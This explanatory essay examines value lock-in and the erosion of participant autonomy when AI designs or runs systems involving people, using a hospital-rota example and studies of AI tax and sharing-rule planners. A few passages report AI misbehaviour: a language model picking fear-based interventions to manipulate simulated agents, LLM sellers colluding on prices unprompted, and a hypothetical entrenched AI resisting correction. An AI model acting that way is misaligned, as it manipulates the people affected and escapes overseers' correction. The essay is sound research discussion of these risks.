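# Value lock-in and participant autonomy when AI helps design systems involving people

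## Systems involving people and the objectives they are optimised for

Tax schedules, work rotas, school assignments and content feeds are systems whose parts include people. Designers can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draw up such systems, run them, or forecast how people will behave in them. Usually someone first defines a measure of success, and a computer then searches for the rules or decisions that maximise it. The measure tends to stay fixed while people's circumstances and values change. One concern is value lock-in, a state in which one set of values has become dominant and is very hard to revise. Another is that people may lose autonomy, the capacity to form their own values and act on them among adequate options.

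### People as parts of a system

A socio-technical system is one whose behaviour depends on people, rules and technology acting together. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, used three examples from aviation to show where the term applies. The tyre of a landing gear works without people as part of the system, while an aeroplane needs a pilot. Civil aviation needs pilots, air-traffic controllers and maintenance staff, as well as licences, insurance and law, and they thought the term "socio-technical" appropriate only for this third example. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, list the components of such systems as technologies, human agents and institutions, using "institutions" to mean written or habitual social rules rather than organisations.

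A participant is a person who lives, works or chooses inside such a system, and a designer is a person who decides how it works. The same person can be both, like a senior nurse who writes the rota and works it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses the wider word "stakeholder" for everyone whom a system involves or affects, so a patient is a stakeholder in a nurses' rota without appearing on it.

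A nursing rota depends on nurses turning up, and nurses have their own views about when they should work. Engineers also think about the people who will use a bridge, but the bridge depends on steel to hold it up, and steel behaves the same way whatever the engineers hope to achieve.

People also respond to a system's design. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI methods for writing social and economic rules, starts from the fact that preferences are private. The designer has to ask people what they want, and they answer with regard to what the answer will get them. Suppose two buyers each submit one sealed bid for an item. If the highest bidder wins at a price announced beforehand, both buyers have reason to overstate what the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the winning bid, both have reason to understate it. If the winner pays the second-highest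 bid, a rational bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The buyers and their preferences are the same in all three cases, and only the mechanism differs. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions or reports into outcomes, such as an auction, a tax schedule or a procedure for requesting days off.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, published in the eighteenth century, Adam Smith describes a "man of system" who expects to arrange a society as a hand arranges chess pieces. This man forgets that each human piece "has a principle of motion of its own".

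Finally, participants can object. Kudina and van de Poel describe a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. The fairness of the result depends partly on the algorithm and partly on whether civil servants can depart from its advice and whether citizens can contest a decision or appeal to someone independent. Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as a distinct kind of feedback that challenges the specification itself, rather than only supplying it with more data as ordinary feedback does.

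Participants often redesign a system from within, as when nurses swap shifts regardless of the rota. Kroes and colleagues thought this was perhaps one of the most significant differences from traditional engineering. Stakeholders hold different views of what an airport, for example, is for, and generally none of them can impose a view on the rest, so the idea of "total design control" becomes doubtful. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, makes a similar point about workplaces, where management's regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. This is evidence against assuming that an optimised system will lock in how people behave. Lock-in is a serious concern where the system, or the managers accountable for its results, prevent people from making such changes.

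### Objectives, and a ward rota

Optimisation is the search for the option that makes some quantity, called the objective or objective function, as large as possible. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) notes that AI safety research has inherited from mechanism design a focus on the end result and a relative indifference to the behaviour that leads there. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the incentives that will produce it. Indifference to how a result is reached does little harm in designing a bridge, but in a system involving people, a designer who looks only at the result can fail to distinguish serving people's wishes from wearing those wishes down.

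An invented hospital ward will serve as the example from here on. In January the ward manager records how many nurses each shift needs and asks the staff which shifts they would like. An optimiser then draws up each month's rota so as to maximise

score = 0.8 × coverage + 0.2 × preferences,

where coverage is the share of required shifts that have a nurse and preferences is the share of the January requests that the rota meets. Suppose rota A fills 98% of shifts and meets 50% of requests, while rota B fills 95% and meets 70%. B wins, by 0.900 to 0.884. Change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 and A wins, by 0.932 to 0.925. Nothing about the nurses or the patients differs between the two calculations.

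*Achieving compromise solutions in nurse rostering by using automatically estimated acceptance thresholds* (Böðvarsdóttir, Smet and colleagues, 2021) reports that most mathematical versions of the nurse rostering problem minimise a single weighted sum of violated wishes and rules, even though the right trade-offs may vary substantially from one case to the next. *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning scheduling problems into formal ones, includes a nurse-rostering task that gives a weight of 1, 2 or 3 to a nurse's request and 100 to a missing nurse, so being one nurse short counts as much as refusing a hundred of the lowest-weighted requests. The creators of the original rostering problem chose those numbers, and *ASTOR* notes that other numbers would express the same order of priorities.

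*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a roster optimiser built for a water purification office in Suita, Japan, which adopted it in May 2026. The person who prepares the roster estimates that the monthly job now takes two to three hours instead of 12 to 18. The optimiser's objective has thirteen terms, with weights from 1 (for falling short of two managers on duty) to 400,000 (for an uneven spread of holidays off). The developers chose the weights through repeated trials and consultation with the roster preparer, keeping the set whose rosters the operational staff judged acceptable. This procedure is sensible and more consultative than the formula alone suggests, but the weights still reflect what a few people found acceptable during development.

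### Decisions that unfold over time

A rota in March affects the ward that the April rota has to deal with. The standard way to describe such a chain is a sequential decision model, which has five parts. The state, s, is the situation at a given step: who works on the ward, how tired they are, what they want. The action, a, is what the optimiser does, in this case the month's rota. The reward, r(s, a), is the score for that month. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The horizon, T, is the number of steps that count. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward,

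E[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)], where each action aₜ = π(sₜ).

After each action the state changes, partly by chance and partly because of the action.

The nurses' preferences can appear in two places in this model. Their preferences this month are part of the state, because they change over time, partly as a result of past rotas. Their January preferences are a constant in r, and no constraint in the model keeps them equal to the current ones.

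The planning horizon, or the period solved as one problem, affects which rules apply and which effects count. Kobayashi and colleagues solved the Suita roster for 245 days as one problem, and then month by month without information from the month before. The monthly version gave too many days off in two weeks that each ran across the end of a month, in 16 cases counted by person and week. The solver broke no rule, because the weekly rule applied only to weeks that fell entirely within one month. A short horizon can also exclude effects on people. If the horizon is one month, changing what nurses will want in the summer does not improve a rota's score, but it might if the horizon is a year.

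### Where AI comes in

AI can propose the rules for systems involving people. Tacchetti and colleagues review neural networks that design auctions, set taxes in simulated economies and find redistribution rules that players vote for. They described this research as largely at the proof-of-concept stage, and reported that practitioners themselves thought the resulting mechanisms were not ready for real use. Researchers have since used language models for similar work. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models search for tax schedules. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), one model designs the mechanism for a group of others, and can add general rules to their instructions and change how many rounds of discussion they get.

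AI can also run rules that people wrote, as the ward's optimiser does. The Suita program is a conventional solver with no learning in it, but that makes little difference here because learned and conventional systems both optimise for the objective they have.

AI can predict how people will respond to rules, which lets a designer test them before applying them to real people. *LLM Economist* fills its simulated society with characters whose incomes and demographics follow census statistics. Tacchetti and colleagues distinguish models that imitate people's past behaviour from models that infer people's goals and assume they will pursue them. They warn that both can perform poorly in conditions unlike those that produced their data, and new rules create such conditions. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) simulated small markets of four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers. Changing only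 the institutional rules, with the agents and their payoffs held constant, shifted the results about as much as large differences between families of language models did. A forecast of how people will react may therefore depend heavily on choices made by the simulation's designer, such as who speaks first and who can see what.

When one AI system proposes the rules and another simulates the public, a design can go through many revisions before any participant has a chance to respond or object.

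### The ward in June

In January, Ana asked for night shifts on her ward because they pay more. Her partner had a baby in April, and by June she needed to be at home at night. The optimiser still assigned her nights and counted each one as a request met. The worry about frozen values is that a system will keep serving the preferences people had when it recorded them, even after those preferences change.

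Ben asked for Sundays off and hardly ever got them. He has stopped raising it, and when the ward next collects preferences he will leave Sunday blank. The score will then rise because there is one fewer hard request to meet. Ben may no longer mind working Sundays, or he may have given up, and nobody can tell which from the form. His case raises the worry that living under the system shifts preferences towards what is easy to satisfy.

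The hospital's directors have started to compare wards by their scores, and the ward manager now treats the score as the goal. Two nurses who want to trade shifts are now refused because the trade would break a January request and lower the ward's score by a fraction of a point. The nurses want the same things as before but have fewer choices, a harm that a survey of their preferences could miss entirely.

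All of this can happen when the optimiser works correctly. The Suita solver proved its eight-month roster optimal in about 177 seconds, but such a proof covers only the weighted sum and the constraints. The ward's June rota could be optimal in the same sense.

### Four senses of "fixed"

A fixed objective is a goal set at design time that the system keeps pursuing, regardless of what participants later value. The phrase covers four things, which do not always occur together.

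The goal may be fixed. The ward's optimiser scores rosters on coverage and requests, and new data will not add other aims, such as having junior nurses work alongside experienced ones. Part of the goal is usually in the constraints, the conditions a solution must satisfy before it is scored. When Kobayashi and colleagues moved a monthly meeting from Thursday to Monday, the Suita problem had no solution, so the program kept the daily headcount fixed and relaxed the rule on weekly days off. Five people got one day off in a September week that should have had two. The output was a draft for staff to review, but the designers had decided in advance which requirement the program would relax.

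The weights can be fixed even when nobody disputes the goal. Everyone on the ward may agree that coverage and preferences both matter, but think by June that weighting them 0.8 to 0.2 is wrong. Stable weights do have an advantage, because a manager who could change them every month could change them to suit a favourite.

The data about people may be fixed, as with Ana's request for nights. The form in which the data is recorded matters as well as its date. In *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025), hospital doctors enter their wishes on screen for each planning period. They can mark a particular duty as impossible, but they can't do the same for their weekly preferences, and they state their weekend preferences once for the whole period. At Suita, the program reads a file of requested days off, but the current version doesn't use it in the objective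 or the constraints, so leave counts only if somebody has entered it as a fixed event.

Lastly, the list of people whose preferences count may be fixed. The ward's January file has no entry for a nurse who joined in May, and it never had one for agency staff or patients. Updating the recorded preferences would not help people who are not in the file. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the same problem at the scale of a society. Researchers who train an AI on people's preferences have to decide which groups to sample and how to combine their answers, and a simple majority vote can override legitimate minority views.

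The objectives these systems are optimised for are mostly a matter of choice. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of AI planning with memory, includes a nurse-rostering test that changes midway. Nurses submit new requests, the weight on fairness rises after a staff survey, and later updates replace the tables of coverage, active nurses, absences and preferences. None of these updates changes the instruction to satisfy coverage first, then consider fairness and preferences.

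## Experiments in which AI designed the rules for a group

Since 2020, researchers have used AI to design tax schedules and sharing rules for small groups, some simulated and some human. The experiments show what kinds of rules the AI produces and, in several cases, whether people like them. They also show how much the researchers decided before the AI began searching for rules, including what would count as a good result.

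The studies from 2020 to 2022 are old by the standards of AI, and their neural networks were far smaller than today's language models. They are still worth studying closely because they state their objectives exactly, and most of them tested the results on people playing for money.

### A tax planner for simulated workers

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a simulated world in which four or ten artificial workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers differ in skill, so one may earn 10 coins for a house and another 30. Each worker learns to maximise its utility, a number that rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. A planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every simulated year, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

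The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. The workers learn to do best under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes give the best result once the workers have adjusted. This learning is unstable because each change in taxes changes which actions bring the workers most reward, and each change in their behaviour changes what the taxes achieve. A worker that faces heavy taxes before it has learned to earn may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for labour and then the taxes, and trained the workers under many random tax schedules before the planner started to learn.

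The planner's best-known objective was

social welfare = equality × productivity,

where productivity is the sum of all incomes, and equality is 1 when every worker holds the same number of coins and 0 when one worker holds them all. Multiplying the two sets a rate of exchange between them. The planner will accept a 10% fall in total income in return for any rise in equality above about 11%. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality than in an economy without taxes and 11% less productivity, which makes the product about 31% higher. Someone who cared more about output, or about the poorest worker in particular, could reject that trade without disputing any of the figures. The researchers also tried a second objective, average utility with extra weight on low earners. With four workers the two objectives led to similar tax schedules, but with ten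 workers the schedules came apart.

The baseline for comparison was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly incomes respond to tax. The AI planner's rates scored higher than the formula's on equality times productivity, by more than 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. In a simpler economy where each worker makes only one decision, the formula is theoretically optimal, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. This is good evidence that the method can find the rates that best meet its objective.

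In the schedule it found for the main four-worker economy, marginal rates (the tax on the next coin earned) are highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the original study's plan differently, with marginal rates above 50% at all incomes and up to 80% for low earners, and doubt that voters would accept it. The rates varied considerably between simulated worlds, so the two descriptions may refer to different runs. Zheng and colleagues say that they cannot offer an intuitive explanation of the schedules, so the only reason they could give a low earner for a high rate is that it maximised the product.

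The 2020 version included a trial with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in which the AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez one. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal", and the 2022 version leaves them out. The large gains over the formula therefore come from simulated workers. Those workers behaved like real taxpayers in one respect. High earners learned to cut their total tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others.

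Besides the objective, the researchers fixed the income brackets, the equal sharing of revenue and the workers' utility function, which stayed the same from year to year. Taxes could change how hard the workers worked but not what they wanted, so this kind of simulation cannot be used to test whether living under a tax regime changes people's values.

### A sharing rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind trained an AI to find a rule that players would vote for. They were trying to avoid writing down a definition of fairness.

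The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the three "tail" players receive between 2 and 10 coins each, depending on the version. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a sharing rule divides it among the players.

If the three tail players each give all 4 of their coins and the head player gives 5 of 10, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The rule the study calls strict egalitarian divides the fund equally, so everyone gets 6.8 coins. The libertarian rule divides it in proportion to the number of coins each player gave, so the head player gets 8 and the others get 6.4 each. The liberal egalitarian rule divides it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player gave, so the head player gets 3.9 and the others get 7.8 each.

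Each of these rules has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player who gives one coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so people learn to give little and rely on what others give. The libertarian rule encourages giving but keeps the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule favours those who started with less, but the head player in the example loses money by contributing. In the experiments, head players' contributions under this rule stayed flat while tail players quickly learned to give more.

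To search for something better, the team first collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot versions of the game. They trained neural networks on these records to predict how many coins a player would give next. They also needed simulated votes. In the pilots, votes depended mostly on how much a rule had paid a player relative to that player's starting coins, so each simulated player voted according to

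probability of voting for A = Φ(relative payout under A − relative payout under B),

where Φ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability.

Next they trained a planner to win as many of these simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among a family of hand-written rules. Each of the planner's 10,000 training updates used 2,048 simulated votes. They then froze the planner's weights and tested it on new people.

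The new participants played under the AI's rule and a rival rule in turn. They knew the rules only as referee A and referee B, and had to learn from experience how each worked. They then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

Among 2,508 players, the AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers also trained a planner on simulated players who were purely self-interested instead of human-like, and 57.2% of another 736 players preferred the original AI to this one. They then recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the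 AI to the referees.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the winning rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they give, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. Players seem to have liked that it made allowances for players who started with fewer coins but not for freeloaders.

The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) breaks the votes down by starting coins. The AI's rule had its narrowest overall win against liberal egalitarian, with 64.5% of the vote when all four players started equal but only 43.5% when the tail players had 2 coins each. The simulated voters had predicted between 51% and 52% in every version. Those predictions were right about the overall winner but didn't show how much the result would depend on inequality among the players, which is what a designer of redistribution would most want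 to know.

### Rules and models that depend on each other

The simulated players in Democratic AI had learned from people who played under other rules. Tacchetti and colleagues see this as an example of a general paradox. A designer needs a model of how people will behave under a rule to find a good one, but training that model requires people who have already played under the rule.

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to overcome this circularity by repeatedly collecting data and training a new planner. They began with a planner that divided the fund at random. Groups played two games under two copies of this planner, without knowing that the copies were identical, and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only through chance variation in how people played, but this gave the researchers a first set of votes. They trained simulated players on the data,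 used those players to train a better planner, and had new people play under two copies of it. They continued for seven cycles, with 1,656 participants.

The final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian rule and treated head players harshly if they gave too little. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, with a p-value just under 0.06, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tacchetti and colleagues call their rule more popular than strong rules designed by humans, which slightly overstates this result. The achievement is still considerable, given that the process started from random sharing and used no hand-written rival in training.

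Perhaps more importantly, simulated players trained on early cycles got steadily worse at predicting people in later ones, so people were contributing and voting differently as the rule changed. This is direct evidence that models of past behaviour do worse under new rules. It is not evidence that people's values changed, since people with constant values would also adapt to new incentives.

Tacchetti and colleagues raise the further difficulty that people who know their behaviour will train the rule may act in ways meant to influence it. This could be a form of manipulation, or the only say that participants have in the design.

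### More money, or a rule that players preferred

In a later study from the same group, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise players' total earnings from a shared pool, rather than votes. The pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. In each round the planner offers units to four players, who keep some and return the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out and nobody can earn more.

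Simple rules did badly in the first experiment, which had 640 participants. When the planner offered everyone equal amounts, only 5% of games reached the last round with all four players still active. When it made offers in proportion to what each player had just returned, more games kept going, but always with fewer than four players. Someone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return.

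The AI's rule produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, with less inequality. It shared more equally when the pool was full. When players kept everything, it usually gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that got them to contribute again.

The researchers then wrote a formula that imitates this behaviour. A fraction w of the offers is an equal share and the remainder depends on what each player last returned, with

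w = (units in the pool / 200)²².

When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. At 180 units, w has already dropped to about 0.1, so the offers are almost entirely proportional. In a final comparison, with 80 groups under each rule, a retrained AI planner earned players more money than the formula did but left them less equal. The players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

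The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers told one set of players how the formula worked, but told those under the AI planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the formula partly because it was explained to them. Even so, the planner's objective, the players' own earnings, was about as benign as a designer could choose, and it still left out something the players cared about. The researchers learned this by asking them afterwards, and the planner's training would not have revealed it.

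### What the players could change, and whether a vote is consent

Participants in all these studies could change their own behaviour, and in two they could also vote, but the researchers decided nearly everything else.

| Study | Objective | Voting rule | Rival rules | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax planner (Zheng and colleagues) | Set by researchers: equality × productivity, or weighted utility | No vote | Researchers chose three | 4 or 10 simulated workers |
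| Democratic AI (Koster and colleagues) | Set by researchers: votes won | One vote each, between two rules | Researchers chose them | Online recruits in the UK and US |
| Iterative method (Balaguer and colleagues) | Set by researchers: votes won | One vote each, between two copies of one rule during training | None in training, one in the final test | Online recruits |
| Common pool (Koster and colleagues) | Set by researchers: total earnings | No vote, but a questionnaire in two experiments | Researchers chose them | Online recruits in the UK and US |

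Koster and colleagues argue that training on votes spares researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective for the problem. One could go further and make a strong case that a winning vote is a form of consent. The players had lived under both rules before they chose, which citizens voting on tax policy seldom get to do. They also had money at stake, and nobody had told them which rule was supposed to be fair.

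The consent is narrow, though, because players could choose one rule over another but could not reject both or propose a third. If the nurses on the hospital ward voted between rota A and rota B, one rota would win, and no nurse could use the ballot to question the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership. They hope language models may help people reach agreement by discussion as well as by voting.

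Majority consent also leaves out those who lose the vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk to minorities and suggest building protections into the objective, much as the law does. Their game understates the danger because its rich minority had something the majority needed. The planner trained on purely self-interested players paid the three tail players and neglected the head player, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. A minority without such leverage could lose every vote and have no way to impose a loss on the majority in return.

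The researchers partly solved the problem of opacity. They gave the Democratic AI planner no memory, so that a simple chart could show how its payouts depended on contributions, but this also meant that it could not take a player's record into account, as the human referees could. The common-pool planner had a memory and was much harder to explain, so its designers wrote the formula. That formula is probably the most useful product of this research for anyone worried about lock-in, because the people governed by it can read it and argue about it.

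The vote in Democratic AI decided the rules for four rounds of a game. If the same frozen network ran for years, a past majority of 54.5% would be poor evidence that people still wanted it. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and describe their method as a way to develop policies, leaving elected people to decide whether to use them.

### Language models as designers and as stand-ins for people

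More recent work uses language models both to design the rules and to act as the participants. In an undated paper, Kleiner has a language model set taxes for simulated workers, who elect the planner in some scenarios. The paper reports higher social welfare than Saez's formulas achieve, though its check against an exact solution covers only two workers. An election with only simulated voters may improve a forecast, but it doesn't involve the consent of any real people.

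The more closely the simulated participants behave like people, the more the forecasts can be trusted. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared language models with human players in public goods games where participants could choose to join institutions that punish free-riding. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders. A planner trained on them could produce a rule suited to a more selfish population than the real one. The same problem had already appeared in Democratic AI, where the rule favoured by self-interested simulated players lost to the one trained on human behaviour.

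Language models also respond to the incentive to misreport. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that they thoroughly misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism, a method of assigning school places in which a family that lists its true first choice can lose its chance at its second. The study recommends publishing explanations of how an institution works, because language models may draw on them and act as the designer intended. If so, a simulated public may respond partly to what people have written about a rule, and its behaviour would be a poor guide to a rule that nobody has written about yet. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that language models acting as sellers have also set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

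In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), a language model chose ways of influencing a simulated network of agents, with the sole aim of raising cooperation. It readily picked intense, fear-themed interventions, timed in bursts and aimed at the best-connected agents, because they were effective. Most people would endorse cooperation as a goal, but an objective that measures only cooperation does not account for the harm of frightening people into it. The researchers added a filter on which interventions the model may select and limits on how strongly the selected ones affect the agents. Both constraints are also part of the design, and the simulated population had no say in them.

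### Generative AI at the drawing board

In all of these experiments, people had chosen the system's purpose before the optimisation began. Designers now use generative AI when choosing a purpose too. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to use a generative AI tool for 20 minutes to sketch an AI product that might support designers three years in the future. Each designer picked one human value to build the concept around, and the researchers interviewed them about how it went.

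The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at saying what it would mean to fulfil the value they had picked. They also considered how a tool's assumptions might pass into the product. If the tool's defaults favour efficiency, for example, efficiency may become one of the product's aims without anyone having chosen it, and Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues expect this would be hard to trace later. The risk is plausible, but the study was small and did not measure it, and nobody built the products. The finding about harms is more immediately useful because, if it holds for participants too, people may contribute more to an objective by objecting to a draft than by answering a question about what they value.

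## What value lock-in is and when it is a fault

People use "value lock-in" for different things, from a world government that lasts as long as civilisation to a program that keeps following preferences its user has outgrown. They also disagree about how hard values must be to change before they count as locked in.

### Definitions, from civilisations to single systems

The strictest definition, in the EA Forum's reference entry *Value lock-in*, covers only a state in which the values determining the long-term future of life from Earth "can no longer be altered". The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good.

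The philosopher William MacAskill uses a looser definition in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to the survey *What is lock in*, he means that one ideology or value system takes control of a region or the whole world and persists for an extremely long time. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical commentary, quotes his example of ancient China, where many philosophies competed during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. By the Song dynasty, ideological change had become much harder but was still possible, so on this view lock-in is a matter of degree.

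In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill returns to the definition and explains why "cannot escape" is a poor test. A ruler who could relax the regime tomorrow but never will is a central case of lock-in. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose five value systems each have a 20% chance of prevailing, and after some event one has a 96% chance and the others 1% each. That event locked in a value system. MacAskill accepts that there is no exact threshold for how large the shift has to be.

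This works well for forecasting. It is less useful for deciding whether anything has gone wrong, because uncertainty also falls when people weigh the arguments and come to agree.

Other writers apply the term to much smaller things. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes how physical objects can lock in values, such as Robert Moses's low bridges in New York, which limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward lock-in" to describe an optimiser holding one person to the preferences it learned at the start. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), lock-in means that some ideas, values or beliefs become dominant and stay so while the alternatives dwindle or vanish.

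Four features recur at every scale: dominance, persistence, loss of alternatives and a high cost of reversal. Together they give a definition that fits a hospital ward as well as a civilisation. A set of values is locked into a system when

- it decides most of what the system does;
- it would probably go on doing so even if many of the people affected came to reject it;
- rival values have dropped out of use or out of reach; and
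- replacing it would cost those people a great deal.

How long something must last to count as "persistent" depends on the system. Ten years is most of a career on one ward but a short time in a country's history.

The definition does not require the values to be bad. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the risks of lock-in, describes the locked-in feature as "typically a negative element of human culture", but its author admits that this definition is a bit vague. Requiring the values to be bad would also prejudge whether locking in a good value can be a fault.

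Several kinds of obstacles can make reversal difficult. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, distinguishes material lock-in, which comes from expensive and long-lived infrastructure, from cognitive and institutional lock-in. On the ward, examples might be a ten-year software contract (material), a habit of equating a good rota with a full one (cognitive), and a hospital policy of comparing wards by score (institutional).

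### Near relatives and hard cases

The word "lock-in" came to this debate partly from economics, where the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used the keyboard to illustrate path dependence, in which remote events, including accidents, have an important influence on the eventual outcome. The layout grew out of attempts to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Probably not many more than 5,000 of these machines existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Then touch typing arrived, adapted to this keyboard. Employers bought machines with the layout typists knew, and typists learned it because employers had those machines. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

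Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists use one term for three different situations, which they illustrate with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways nobody could have known, choosing VHS was regrettable but not a mistake at the time. The choice was a remediable error only if people knew, or could feasibly have found out, that Beta was worth choosing. Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are much rarer than the literature suggests, and they dispute the evidence that QWERTY is one.

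In value lock-in, the standard people would use to judge the alternatives is itself hard to change. The keyboard is not an example, whoever is right about typing speeds. Typists who disagree about layouts still want much the same thing, to type quickly and comfortably, and a typist can change layouts without anyone's permission. David mentions a 1980s computer with a switch for changing layouts.

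Stable agreement is also different from lock-in. Suppose a hospital ward has given parents of newborns first choice of shifts for thirty years, and the staff reaffirm the rule every spring. The rule is dominant and persistent, but the staff would end it if they changed their minds. But endorsement alone does not prove that a value isn't locked in. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a future dictatorship whose citizens support it because someone designed them to. The test for lock-in has to be whether disagreement could arise and have an effect.

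A deliberate commitment is harder to classify. Suppose a smoker tells a shopping assistant program to refuse any later request for cigarettes, and it refuses when he asks for a packet two weeks later. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that request. They think it may be unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her present autonomy.

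Economists call this precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices on purpose. Its value depends on being hard to undo. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical study, models an AI that restricts what its user can do. The restriction makes the user's cooperation credible, so people who cooperate only if others do are willing to cooperate too. If the AI dropped the restriction on request, the user's cooperation would no longer be credible. The smoker's arrangement is a commitment rather than lock-in as long as he can walk to a shop and buy cigarettes himself. If the assistant handled all his purchases and nobody could override it, the same request would come close to locking him in.

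A bill of rights meets the definition to some degree. Amending the United States Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a right can survive even when most citizens oppose it. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary law is called constitutional entrenchment. It isn't absolute, since Americans entrenched the prohibition of alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. But entrenchment is meant to protect certain values from shifting majorities, so it is more reasonable to conclude that some lock-in is defensible than to deny that a bill of rights locks values in.

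Finally, suppose nobody has revised the ward's rota formula for ten years. This could be neglect, and if the manager would change the weights in an afternoon once someone asked, nothing is locked in. But suppose the hospital has tied the ward's budget to its score, nurses who disliked the pattern have left, and the manager has replaced them with nurses it suits. If surveyed, the staff would now say they were fairly content, and a nurse who wanted something else would have few allies and no procedure to use. The formula now meets every part of the definition of lock-in, even though nobody decided to lock in the weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

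### The argument against lock-in

The case against letting this happen has four premises:

1. People's present values are incomplete or partly mistaken.
2. A fixed objective keeps acting on the values that someone recorded.
3. The system alters the conditions in which revisions arise and are heard.
4. Reversal grows dearer with time.

If all four hold, a system with a fixed objective will keep pursuing some mistaken or outdated values after people could have corrected them, and delay will make correction less likely.

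**Incomplete values.** *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people can never specify everything they want at one time, so any objective will omit something they later recognise as important. Its example is an AI system from 2026 that gives too little weight to digital sentience and is too entrenched to change when people come to care about the issue by 2050. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers some historical support, citing the abolition of slavery as moral progress and arguing that present societies probably have blind spots too.

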